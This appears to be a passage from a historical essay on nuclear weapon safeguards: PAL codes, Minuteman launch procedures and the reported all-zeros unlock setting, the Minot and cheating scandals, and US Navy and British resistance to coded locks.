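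A declassified proposal from January 1961, based on Agnew's idea, is consistent with the general reasoning. It put the receiving half of the lock somewhere hard to reach, connected it by cable to a socket on the outside, and had it interrupt the arming circuits. But that was a prototype, and a weapon that relies on a skin instead of awkward access has a different weakness. Someone who got through the skin without triggering it might soon get past the switches behind it. Bellovin concludes that bypassing a Category F lock does not appear possible, but his evidence is what the locks' builders and their colleagues have published, which no outsider can check.

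A lock's designers are the people most likely to know a way around it. FedTech (2014) describes a Livermore project meant to guard against them too. Its leader, Mark Hart, proposed giving weapon components unique identification numbers so that they would work only with permission from the president and secretary of defence. Without that permission, even the people who had designed and built the parts would be unable to make them work. The project received $2 million over three years, a budget for research rather than deployment.

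### Looking after the codes

A lock works only while the right people, and nobody else, know the code. Cotter and Smith were responsible for arranging this in Europe, and worked with military officers on a system for storing the codes and releasing them once the president gave authority. Kennedy's order had not specified where to keep the codes, so the group had to decide. Each extra location gave a thief or a rebellious officer another place to look, but with too few locations, units could be cut off from their codes, as Lemnitzer had worried.

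The batteries in the PAL equipment and their chargers also became unreliable, and Sandia sent two engineers, Gene Ives and Ken Flynn, to help crews with the hardware and procedures. According to Stevens, the visits eased some of the extreme resentment among officers, who felt that civilians had forced the locks on them and then supplied ones that did not work properly. Their complaint about faulty equipment was reasonable, because an authorised crew could not unlock a weapon with a decoder whose battery was dead.

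Codes also need changing when people who know them leave, and after someone releases a code in a crisis. Someone must take equipment to each weapon, enter the old code, set a new one, and make sure that headquarters' records match. An error in the records could leave a weapon that nobody can unlock. Over three or four decades, the armed services accumulated different code equipment for different weapons, and the equipment itself became difficult to maintain.

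Sandia began work on the replacement system in 1995 and had it running for weapons in Europe in the early 2000s, according to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*. The system consists of 14 hardware and software products with about 160,000 lines of code, and the field equipment fits into a small suitcase. Crews can use it to change the codes of suitably equipped weapons without the codes ever appearing unencrypted. The older equipment presumably exposed them at some point, so a person handling a routine code change might have learned a code without trying to.

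Code management may be the least tested part of the system. Stevens defines Sandia's blackhatting as covering only the protective hardware, not code management or other administrative procedures, though other agencies may have examined those. Sandia's best-known attackers targeted the switch, but people in the field who might misuse a weapon were more likely to come across a code than to defeat a lock designed by a national laboratory.

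### The claim about public-key cryptography

One story connects the locks to public-key cryptography, the mathematics that now protects online banking. In ordinary cryptography the sender and the receiver share one secret key, whereas in public-key cryptography each person has a published key and a private key. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the owner of the private key can read. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the published key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

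Public-key signatures would be useful in a nuclear weapon's lock. A lock that checks a code must contain something to check it against, which a skilled thief might extract. A lock that checked signatures could hold only a published key, which would not be worth extracting. Signatures would also show who sent an order, which a shared code cannot do because anyone who knows the code can send it.

Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle published the idea of public-key cryptography in the 1970s. British government cryptographers had secretly discovered it a few years earlier, and Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, has claimed without giving evidence that his agency had it a decade before Diffie and Hellman. At a 1993 gathering in honour of the Sandia mathematician Gus Simmons, the retired NSA cryptographer Jim Frazer said that Kennedy's 1962 order on nuclear weapon locks had been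 the basis for the invention, and Simmons agreed.

Bellovin looked for evidence and thought he had found a hint in Wiesner's remark that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use. According to *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013), Bellovin took "deter" to imply that the government wanted to be able to prove afterwards who had ordered a weapon's use, and he suspected that this requirement led to the NSA's invention.

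The word "deter" comes from the four objectives for the locks in Wiesner's memo. There it is only a modest claim about how hard the lock would be to beat, and none of the four objectives concerns identifying the culprit.

Simmons's own history also suggests that the locks did not use public-key cryptography. Just before Frazer spoke, Simmons told the audience that he learned of the method from a column in *Scientific American*. Stevens records that Simmons ran Sandia's blackhatting of the tamper-resistant locks in the 1960s. If the NSA had developed the method for PALs, it seems not to have told the man in charge of attacking them. Bellovin found no requirement for public-key methods in the locks and no sign that they used them, apart from a late-1980s prototype that never went into service. The codes are also far too short, since twelve decimal digits amount to about 40 bits and the NSA's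 David Boak put the necessary size of a public key at around 1,000 bits in 1981.

Boak's estimate comes from a lecture to NSA newcomers, classified secret at the time. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981) presents public-key cryptography (PKC) as an outgrowth of private interest in codes, puts "invention" in quotation marks, and lists the method's drawbacks at length. The NSA was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future", Boak wrote, though he thought it might help with sending new conventional keys to small groups of users. This would be an odd thing to hear at the NSA if the agency had invented the method for nuclear weapons fifteen years earlier. The passage isn't conclusive, because censors have blacked out part of it and Boak might not have known about a closely guarded nuclear project. He could even have meant the quotation marks as a hint that someone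 had invented the method before the academics did.

Bellovin's remaining suggestion is that the need to authenticate orders led the NSA to digital signatures, which the British had not invented. That would fit Frazer's statement and the absence of public-key methods from the locks, since the signatures could have been used on the messages rather than in the locks. The only evidence so far is one well-placed official's recollection and a nod from another.

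## Minuteman crews: two keys and an unlock code reported to be all zeros

Allies had no part in launching Minuteman missiles, so the controls had to restrain Americans, above all the two officers on duty in each underground control centre. A squadron had 50 missiles and five of these centres. Each crew monitored ten missiles in silos several miles away, but cables linked all the squadron's centres and silos, so each crew could send commands to all 50.

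### From the alarm to the key turn

Minuteman crews began preparing for a launch order at the change of shift. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, an appendix to a history of the Minuteman, describes the handover largely from the recollections of Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant. The arriving officers used a special viewer to check the tamper seals on the launch panels. They then went through the contents of a small red box, which held two launch keys and the documents for authenticating orders. Each officer put a combination lock on the box, so neither could open it alone.

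When an order came in, the officers copied it onto a template for that type of message to check for missing or garbled parts. To authenticate a launch order, they compared part of it with a one-time code that nobody had been able to see until then. If a code's container showed damage, the Air Force replaced the code. How the order reached the crew made no difference, and missile crews had a saying that you acted on a launch order if it authenticated, even if the cook brought it down with your lunch.

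Each officer then took a key to a separate console, and they turned the keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Turning the keys sent one launch vote to the missiles, which needed a second vote from another control centre or an airborne command post before they would launch.

*The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (Blair and Brewer, 1977) describes what happened when a missile received only one launch vote. Bruce Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974. A missile lifted off about eight seconds after receiving two votes, but with only one it waited for hours, and every other launch centre in the squadron received an automatic warning. Crews in those centres could then cancel the launch with an inhibit command, which they tested every day using the real code. The Air Force allowed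 the slow single-vote launch so that the last surviving crew could still retaliate after an attack had destroyed the other four.

If two centres acted together, the other three could not stop them. A single crew also could not block an authorised launch. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the current Minuteman III, reports that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit a proper order. The voting rules therefore guard against both a single rogue crew and a single reluctant one.

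The single vote was the weak point. Blair's 2008 letter, published by Arms Control Wonk as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer*, lists ways in which one crew's vote might succeed even though the other centres had survived. For instance, their crews might be confused or negligent, or saboteurs might have interfered with them. Crews also had a much cruder remedy for a missile that seemed to be launching by itself. According to Blair (2015), a security team would park a truck in neutral on the silo's lid, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open.

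### Choosing the second person

The two-person rule depends on both people being reliable, which the Air Force tries to ensure through the Personnel Reliability Program. Launch officers need a Top Secret clearance, and their commanders look for signs of instability in their personal histories. Debts, a death in the family or a drug that causes drowsiness can take an officer off duty until the problem has passed. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* stresses that this is not held against the officer, presumably because officers who feared for their careers would hide their troubles. Members must also watch one another and report anything odd. Commanders have lost their jobs for running the programme badly.

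Wiese describes the programme as screening out officers more likely to launch without an order and officers less likely to turn the key when ordered. The Air Force has taken the second risk seriously. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* reported that future launch officers took psychological tests of their willingness to fire, watched films of the aftermath of Hiroshima, and signed a statement. In the 1970s, the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

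Screening matters because the two-person rule prevents an unauthorised launch only if at least one officer would refuse to take part. Suppose, with invented figures, that one launch officer in a thousand would join in an unauthorised launch. If the Air Force paired officers at random and neither influenced the other, both would be willing in only one crew in a million. But if a willing officer could persuade an unwilling partner half the time, the figure would rise to about one crew in a thousand, and most of the benefit of the second person would be lost.

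Crews normally served together for long periods to build teamwork. Blaze, a computer security researcher who has written about the older Titan II missile, suggests that such closeness could expose both partners to the same temptations and irrational ideas, though he sees why the Air Force would prefer cohesive crews, who can launch a missile quickly. The Minuteman's second vote reduced this problem because it had to come from people in another capsule, who were less likely to share the same ones.

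### A spoon and a piece of string

The two keys were supposed to be too far apart for one person to launch alone. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin described how an officer got around this by fastening a spoon to one key, tying a string to the spoon, and pulling the string while turning the second key by hand at the other console. The spoon presumably acted as a lever, since a string alone cannot twist a key.

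Bellovin was repeating what he had read, and his remark that every launch officer discovered the trick independently is probably an exaggeration. Blair is a better witness, but his account is vaguer. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Blair had worked out how to launch missiles by himself and told the article's writer how, but it omits the method and gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another. The National Park Service describes Blair as responsible for ten missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more, so he could not have launched 150 with a spoon and string in his own capsule. He may have been thinking of a forged order. In 1977 he and Brewer had warned that launch officers could compose a false order that other centres would accept as genuine, although they thought this would take one person in each of two centres.

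Even if the spoon worked exactly as Bellovin described, it was a poor way for one officer to start a war, because it replaced only one of the four people a normal launch required. The officer would still have needed the partner's combination to get both keys out of the red box. Even then, the officer would have cast only a single launch vote, which the other crews would have had hours to cancel.

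It matters more as evidence about the two-person rule. The rule is meant to ensure that two people agree, but the equipment could only detect whether two switches had turned at once. The designers assumed that nobody could turn both switches without a partner's help. They also assumed that a partner who had not agreed would notice and interfere, which a sleeping partner would not do.

In the early years, the Air Force required both officers to stay awake and sent two crews to each site to alternate 12-hour shifts. Blair (2015) maintains that crews slept on duty anyway and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. In his 2008 letter, he added that when one officer napped, the one on watch often fell asleep too, and that some crews pulled the alarm circuit breakers to rest better. If he is right, the officers might have slept through part of the few hours in which they were supposed to cancel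 a rogue vote.

The current consoles are harder to cheat. Wiese reports that a launch vote now requires turning a key and three other switches simultaneously. Gizmodo's *In Nuclear Silos, Death Wears a Snuggie*, by a former launch officer, explains that this takes four hands. One person would have to turn two switches by hand and two more at a distance, which a spoon would probably not make possible, though the equipment still cannot identify who is turning them.

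### The locks on the silos

While engineers were rushing locks to Europe, the Pentagon had not decided whether to put them on the Minuteman. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum of 10 August, the US Department of Defense postponed the decision until it had received and considered a feasibility report.

It is less clear how the locks came to be ordered. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons in NATO commands, though many articles trace the Minuteman locks to it. Bellovin, in a comment on the blog Making Light, calls that link "just wrong" and writes only that somebody later ordered coded switches for the silos, citing no document. The other evidence is the memory of Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, who told Blair in January 2004 that he had personally seen to it that the Minuteman force got its locks.

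Blair then told McNamara that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied, according to Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. Blair wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had quietly set the locks to eight zeros so that they could never delay a launch. He recalled that when he was a launch officer, the crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. He wrote that the practice ended in 1977.

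In his 1977 article with Brewer, however, Blair wrote that the control centres had no permissive action links and that the Air Force was only then introducing something similar. Both statements could be true if the centres had a coded panel that gave no real protection. Blair may also have had good reason not to publish the combination in an article about terrorism.

After the story resurfaced in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force about it, and its answer became public in January 2014. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Air Force's reply that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, "as claimed by Dr. Bruce Blair". Blair responded the following year by citing the Air Force's own manuals and an official history.

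### What the records settle

The crew's panel had eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials for entering a code. In the unclassified technical manual in force in June 1973, the Air Force told crews that the dials would normally be "set at 00000000", and a photograph in the manual shows them that way. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned one switch by 45 degrees. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code.

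By March 1978 the crews had a new panel, whose wheels normally rested at a position marked P7. The checklist also had an extra step, in which a crew member entered an unlock code before turning the switch.

SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, explains the difference. Until then each control centre had an "independent launch capability", which SAC set out to remove by taking the enabling code out of the centre. Crews would instead receive the code as part of the launch order, and the missiles would not launch without it. This shows that Blair was right on the point that matters most for control, that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles.

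It is harder to say whether the eight zeros were "the code". According to the 1973 manual, as Blair quotes it, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent it to the missiles. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes a decoder inside each missile that held its code as a pattern of posts set to 0 or 1. The eight digits on the wheels might therefore have been only a setting that let another, stored code through, though the passages Blair quotes don't show how the panel used the wheels. If they were only a setting, the Air Force's denial that eight zeros had ever enabled a missile could be true, along with Blair's statement that crews had to have the wheels at zero. The denial would still have misled Congress, whose members presumably wanted to know whether the lock had stopped anyone.

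The dates in the popular story are also too broad. Nextgov describes press reports that the zeros lasted from 1962 to 1977. But the Pentagon had not yet decided on locks for Minuteman in August 1963, and Blair's experience covers only 1972 to 1974. He found that no manual in the series going back to 1962 mentioned an unlock code before 1978. This shows that crews never had to enter one before then, but not that a panel with zeros existed throughout. Bellovin adds that the journalist Eric Schlosser confirmed the zeros with a second person for *Command and Control*, his 2013 history of American nuclear weapons.

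The evidence that SAC intended to defeat the lock is thinner. It is mainly Blair's word, and the Air Force printed the setting in an unclassified manual, so it was not much of a secret. It is still quite believable that McNamara didn't know the setting, because a defense secretary would have little reason to read a launch crew's checklist.

Until 1977, people and keys were the only barriers inside the control centre. Blair and Brewer reported that thousands of visitors a year entered working control centres without a security clearance. Visitors gave a name and social security number, which usually nobody checked, and up to about eight could go in together. The instructions for launching a missile were unclassified. Blair and Brewer compared the crews to airline pilots expected to deal with hijackers unaided, and warned that a group seizing two centres might be able to launch a squadron of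 missiles. The Air Force assured them that it had corrected the weaknesses but would not tell them how.

### Why anyone would want a lock set to zero

SAC feared that crews would receive a genuine order to retaliate but lack the unlock code. Wiesner had told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the codes, and by setting them to all zeros, SAC in effect gave them to the crews.

Blair wrote in his 2008 letter that the Air Force got round the codes, without telling the Pentagon or the White House, because it feared losing the American leadership. This fear had some basis, since declassified studies described in Blair's (2014) review of Schlosser's book concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Presidents had also given senior commanders authority to launch in some circumstances.

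Bellovin emphasises resentment more. Senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order for locks as an insult. According to Bellovin's Making Light comment, General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, was still complaining in 1964 that the locks showed a lack of trust in the military, and Schlosser found that Power had worked quite successfully to delay them. Resentment and concern about military risk are hard to separate, since an officer who resented the locks had good reason to stress the risk.

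The argument for setting the code to zeros is weaker than it sounds. Wiesner's point that a code could travel with the order to fire applied to the Minuteman too, so the lock would add a new danger only if someone entitled to give the order had survived but did not have the code. SAC could deal with that by giving the codes to more headquarters. Blair's letter describes such an arrangement after the change, with codes dispersed among military commanders so that an attack on the top command posts could not prevent a launch. The Air Force could have done the same much earlier, though, as in Europe, there would have been more places where a code could go astray.

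SAC finally made the lock work to save money. It wanted fewer launch officers and planned, under its Rivet Save programme, to let one member of each crew sleep on duty. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* reports that the programme cut the number of crew members by a third and shortened duty tours from 36 hours to 24. SAC's historian recorded that the modified panels were meant "to prevent unauthorized launch" while one officer slept. Bellovin attributes the change to Blair's complaints to Congress, and Blair's 2004 column suggests the same, but Blair's later account and SAC's history say the reason was to reduce staff. The complaints may also have helped.

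So the code replaced some of the protection that a second officer on watch was supposed to provide. Blair still thought the trade doubtful, and considered napping a breach of the two-person rule. For preventing unauthorised launches, though, the trade was probably a good one. A sleeping partner cannot object and an awake one may be persuaded, but neither can supply a code held at a headquarters hundreds of miles away.

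The lock failed because the organisation that chose its code did not want it to stop anything, and the officials who thought the missiles were locked never checked. It is hard to blame the zeros on design or upkeep, since the designers had provided a way to enter a code and the crews kept the panel exactly as their manual instructed.

### Minot and the cheating scandal

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles bound for Barksdale, a base in Louisiana, where the Air Force was to retire them. All of the missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day, and sat there for hours before anyone noticed the mistake. The warheads were out of proper custody for about 36 hours.

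A coded lock or a pair of keys would have made no difference, because nobody had tried to steal or use the weapons. Air Force investigators found that successive groups of airmen had skipped required checks, and that the bomber's navigator had inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the dummies. Plenty of people were present at each stage, but each group apparently trusted the one before. This was a failure of upkeep, because any one of the skipped checks would have caught the mistake. In June 2008, after the military had also mistakenly shipped fuses for Minuteman nose cones to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out both the civilian and the military head of the Air Force.

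AP's *Air Force sidelines 17 nuke officers* (2013) described an internal email complaint about a culture of indifference among launch crews, at least one deliberate breach of missile safety rules, and officers unwilling to report colleagues who broke the rules. The Air Force said the lapses had never put the missiles at risk.

Early in 2014, an investigation into illegal drugs uncovered cheating on proficiency tests at Malmstrom, a Minuteman base in Montana. Officers there had been sharing answers to the tests, which they took three times a month, according to New York Magazine (2017). KCRW's *Cheating Scandal Rocks Air Force Nuclear Missile Crews* reported that 34 officers had lost their launch duties, and the number under suspicion later passed 90.

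The cheating mattered to the two-person rule because two officers who had copied the same answers might have the same gaps in their knowledge and miss each other's mistakes. It also undermined the reliability programme, which depends on colleagues reporting one another, because dozens of officers had cheated or known about the cheating.

The tests themselves contributed to the cheating. *Testing, Cheating and Cynicism in the ICBM Force* (Mladenka and Wilson, 2014) cites a former launch officer who told *Time* magazine that commanders called the tests ridiculous and warned that anyone who took them honestly would never win promotion. Officers needed perfect scores, not just competence, to get ahead, so a crew member with a real weakness had a strong reason to hide it. The Arms Control Association reported that the new Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, wanted to reduce the testing burden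 and suggested bonus pay and medals for the crews. Some former missile officers and outside experts doubted that this would be enough, because they saw the job as a career dead end.

The cheating was therefore partly the fault of the system's design. The Air Force required junior officers to show flawless knowledge of a task they would almost certainly never perform, and their commanders had little interest in finding out whether the officers had that knowledge.

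## The US Navy and Britain: long resistance to coded locks

The Air Force accepted locks on its Minuteman silos and then left them open. The US Navy refused to have locks on its ballistic-missile submarines until the 1990s. Until then, its submarine crews had everything on board that they physically needed to fire their missiles, as British crews still do.

The Navy had allies in Congress in 1962, when Holifield told General Lemnitzer that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not want locks for "the fail safe type of thing", by which he presumably meant guarding against American crews. Submarines carried no allied pilots and were hard for a thief to find, so the Navy's own sailors were the only people a PAL would need to keep out.

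The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, a letter from an Admiral Holland who had directed nuclear warfare planning on the Navy staff, dates the controversy over locks to the late 1970s. Holland wrote that advocates of land-based missiles raised it first, followed by academics, the most eloquent of whom had served with the Air Force's weapons. Jerry Miller, who had helped run a 1961 war game on whether submarines could survive an attack, was equally suspicious of the critics' motives. In a letter to the League in about 1987, he wrote that the better the Trident missile submarines looked, the more of the deterrence budget they would get, so some people would welcome a flaw in them. He accepted that other critics were sincerely worried, but thought they did not understand "special trust and confidence", a phrase from American officers' commissions. He also feared that locks would make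 Trident less reliable, but did not estimate by how much and suggested that some young lieutenants work it out.

### The argument from silence

Submarines survive by hiding, and a radio transmission can give one away. In the Second World War, the Allies located German submarines by their transmissions and read their messages, and by 1943 convoys were steering round them (Holland, 1988). A missile submarine on patrol therefore listens but does not normally answer, so it could not easily ask for a missing code. If a surprise attack destroyed every headquarters that held the codes, the weapons designed to survive such an attack would be useless. Lemnitzer raised this objection in 1962, and it is more serious for a boat that may be alone for weeks.

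The Navy undercut this argument whenever it defended its submarines against the charge that nobody could reach them. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, written around 1988, the Navy Department official John Weinstein called that charge a myth. He wrote that if Washington transmitted a launch order, the submarines would receive it. Relay aircraft were always in the air over the Atlantic and the Pacific, and other transmitters operated on land, on ships and in airborne command posts. An agency outside the Navy assessed communications on every patrol and found that contact with submarines on alert had been almost unbroken for two decades.

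Weinstein also quoted a 1984 memorandum from the chief of naval operations, which forbade a submarine commander to fire nuclear weapons without specific authorisation from the president or the president's successor. Wiesner's answer to Lemnitzer, that the code can travel with the order, therefore applied to submarines too. Locks would still have drawbacks, such as faulty equipment or a surviving command post without the right codes, but these are a much smaller objection than the Navy's.

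### Who did what in an American launch

The Navy's other defence was that a launch needed too many people for anyone to carry it out without permission. Weinstein summarised the safeguards from a 1986 Navy memorandum. Roughly in order, they worked like this:

1. The launch order arrives by radio. A two-person team authenticates it, and the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, separately do the same.
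2. The team works out from the order which missiles to fire, and the captain and executive officer check the answer.
3. The captain and executive officer each give the crew a launch authorisation in a set format. One without the other is not enough.
4. Several people unlock the equipment. Only a two-person team can get at the keys to the fire control system, which prepares the missiles. Only the captain can get at the keys to the launchers.
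5. The captain and the weapons officer confirm that the missiles have the right targets.
6. The weapons officer, who alone controls the firing key, fires. The captain can stop the process at any point.

PBS NewsHour watched a shortened drill of this kind aboard the USS Pennsylvania, in which the crew simulated launching three missiles. The weapons officer's firing key looked like a black joystick.

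At least five people have a named role in these steps, one more than in a normal Minuteman launch. But all five are on the same submarine under one captain, and no other crew can cancel their launch the way neighbouring Minuteman crews could. An Ohio-class submarine like the Pennsylvania could carry up to 24 missiles.

### The Kirkpatrick review

The change came from outside the Navy, through the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction, which Defense Secretary Richard Cheney set up and which reported in 1992. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes three working groups on security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups fed into them, including one on devices for positive control. The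 committee heard from experts outside government, used red teams (people assigned to attack a plan or system) and recorded dissent from the study groups' results.

Cheney asked whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out a proper order on time. He also asked whether it would be desirable and feasible to put coded control devices on the Navy's nuclear weapons, and to fit all American weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch.

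Most of the committee's findings are still classified, so its opinion of the Navy's procedure is not public. The committee may have found a weakness in the crews' safeguards, or it may simply have thought that a lock now had few drawbacks. The published findings lend some support to the second explanation. In them, the committee wrote that the threat of a massive surprise attack on the United States had virtually disappeared, and the Navy's case against locks depended on that threat.

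The committee recommended a device that would make the missiles unusable without a message from outside the submarine. The Pentagon's review of its nuclear forces adopted the idea in September 1994. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced that every American nuclear weapon system, "including submarines", should have coded control devices by 1997. The review also ended the option of carrying nuclear weapons on surface ships, so the question of locks no longer applied to carriers. NTI found that the work on submarines finished in 1996 or 1997 and that the new system was fully in place by 1 October 1997, so the date usually given is right.

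The new device is closer to the Positive Enable System on land-based missiles than to a PAL, as popular accounts call it, because it controls the missile system and not the warhead. In most descriptions of the procedure since then, the launch order includes the combination to an onboard safe, which holds a key the crew needs to fire. The device prevents an unauthorized launch even if the captain has persuaded the whole crew to take part.

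The committee's other idea, a way to destroy a missile or bomb in flight, seems never to have been adopted. One of its study groups looked at five methods, but NTI found very little public information on what the Pentagon did about them. A president apparently still has no way to stop a weapon after launch.

Holland's letter, written after the installation, shows that the Navy still resented the locks after it had stopped resisting them. He complained that people who wanted further devices believed "mechanical interlocks are superior to personal ones" and were really aiming for nuclear disarmament. According to Berghofer (2025), NTI and several other organisations have campaigned since March 2020 for nuclear-armed states to carry out their own independent fail-safe reviews.

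### Britain's bicycle key

Britain built its own air-dropped bomb, the WE.177, which entered service in 1966. By 1977 it had 270 of them (Walker 2019, *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*). In 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed these bombs by turning a bicycle lock key, and that they had no other safeguard, not even a combination lock, to stop a thief who had the key (Smith 2007, *British nukes were protected by bike locks*).

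According to Walker, ministers' long arguments over the WE.177 in 1962 were about explosive power and cost rather than locks. The Air Ministry wanted up to 300 kilotons, the Minister of Defence thought 10 was enough for a tactical weapon, and a Treasury minister wanted to cancel the project. Vic Macklen, a senior Ministry of Defence official, complained in 1977 that Britain had never had any positive policy on such weapons, only what officials could get past ministers case by case. Officials in that position were unlikely to propose an expensive lock. Yet Kennedy's 1962 lock programme included American weapons meant for British forces. If Washington carried it out as planned, some British units would have needed a code to use an American bomb and a small key to use a British one.

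In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Defence Secretary Denis Healey that the government would need to be certain its weapons were under "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might, in difficult circumstances, "act in defiance of their clear orders". The Navy was defending its officers' honour, and it did not address whether the government could enforce its orders if an officer defied them. Smith reports that the Navy's opposition prevented the change.

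Ministers told Parliament very little about whether British weapons had such locks. In November 1978 the MP Norman Atkinson asked whether British nuclear submarines had mechanisms linked to the government that would prevent a commander firing on his own initiative. Hansard (1978) records Defence Secretary Fred Mulley's answer that "stringent measures" kept all British weapons under the closest political control, but he did not mention any mechanism. In 1995, when Britain was installing American-made Trident missiles, Lord Kennet asked whether they would have coded devices like the American ones, and whether Britain alone would control them. The minister would not comment on the detail, but repeated that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard (1995)).

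His emphasis on independence points to a political difficulty with locks. A coded lock on an American missile would invite suspicion that Washington held the code, and the UK Defence Journal now cites the absence of PALs as evidence that Britain alone controls Trident. Kennet evidently realised that a lock whose codes only Britain held would not have given Washington a veto, but the government might have struggled to persuade the public of that.

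### The letters of last resort

The fullest explanation from the official side comes from Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was the ministry's senior nuclear policy officer. In *United Kingdom*, Gower writes that British submarines have no PALs, physical or electronic, because of the "last resort" policy. Because Britain is small, an enemy might hope to kill the prime minister and any deputies and wreck the communications system in one strike. The government wants a submarine to be able to retaliate even when nobody is left to give an order, so that no enemy has that hope. Gower infers that each boat sails with everything it needs to launch against a wide range of adversaries.

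The instructions for that situation are in a letter. Soon after taking office, each prime minister hears the options from Cabinet Office staff and writes to the submarine commanders. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* describes four identical handwritten letters, one for each submarine, each kept in a safe inside another safe. According to Forces News, the prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to put the boat under American or Australian command, or to decide for himself. The captain opens the letter only after several days of checks lead him to conclude that nobody with authority is left.

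The government kept the arrangement officially secret until 2008, when it cooperated with a BBC radio programme. Even then, the Ministry of Defence at first refused to confirm or deny whether it held information about the letters, which its own internal review in 2015 called "overly-cautious" (Pashby, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*). Healey told the programme that he would not have retaliated had the decision come to him (Arms Control Wonk, *Trident on the Radio*, 2008). Gower would answer that the enemy cannot know this, so the possibility of retaliation deters whatever the letter contains.

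The prime minister normally sends a British launch order from a secure site, usually the bunker under the Ministry of Defence, and two operators handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode it using two separate sets of cryptographic material. These steps prove that an order is genuine, but the missiles can be fired without one.

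The British exemption is more coherent than the American one was. American rules never allowed a captain to fire without a message, so putting a code in the message didn't stop him from doing anything the rules permitted. British rules do provide for a captain who has heard nothing, and he couldn't fire if the code were held ashore. The government could seal a code in the same safe as the letter. Breaking open the safe would be some obstacle to a crew that meant to fire, but the code would still be on board. Britain could instead spread the codes among surviving headquarters and aircraft, as the Americans do, but a small country has fewer places to put them.

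One of the options in the letter, telling the captain to decide for himself, is also a form of predelegation. It gives one officer the authority as well as the ability to start a nuclear strike, and only the prime minister who wrote the letter would know.

### How separate the crew's judgements are

When *Newsnight* broadcast its report, the Ministry of Defence replied that its controls were tested and audited, and that a launch needed key individuals from a ship's company of 150 (World Socialist Web Site (2007)). The US Navy had said much the same. Needing several people would stop a lone madman, who could not carry out all the steps himself, but it would stop a captain only if the others refused him.

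Suppose, again with invented figures, that five people must cooperate and that one officer in a thousand would join an unauthorised launch. If their choices were independent, all five would be willing in about one crew in a million billion. But if a willing captain could get each of the other four to join half the time, it would happen in one crew in 16,000. If he succeeded nine times in ten, it would happen in about one in 1,500. A larger crew adds little protection if its members tend to do what the captain tells them, and naval training encourages them to. Most of the sailors involved do not see the order. Their officers tell them it is genuine, and they practise acting on that. Gower writes that crews on patrol carry out firing drills relatively frequently, some as far as a simulated launch.

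In the comments beneath Gower's essay, Robert Forsyth described how he and his captain had dealt with this. Forsyth, who left the Royal Navy in 1981, had been second in command of a submarine carrying Polaris, Trident's predecessor. He wrote that the two had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. If an order came while the BBC was still broadcasting *The Archers*, a long-running radio soap opera, they would pause, and might even break radio silence to phone home. Gower accused them of insubordination that had "left a gaping hole in UK and NATO security". Forsyth replied that it was a proper discussion of their orders, and that he would have fired in the circumstances for which they had prepared.

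Gower is probably right on the narrow point, because an enemy who knew about the agreement would have had less to fear from an order to fire first. But the episode is more of a problem for the ministry's defence than either of them acknowledged. The two most senior officers on board had privately agreed on their answer, and nobody found out until Forsyth told the story. They agreed on restraint, but the procedure would have been no better at detecting an agreement to fire.

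A crew can also question a valid order, which a lock cannot do. Forsyth, by his account, would have turned on the radio before acting on one. Lewis and Tertrais mention reports that American captains are expected to make contact if a launch order seems out of place. Replacing the crew's judgement with a lock would be a mistake, but the American submarines kept their procedure when they got the code, so adding a lock did not require giving up that judgement.

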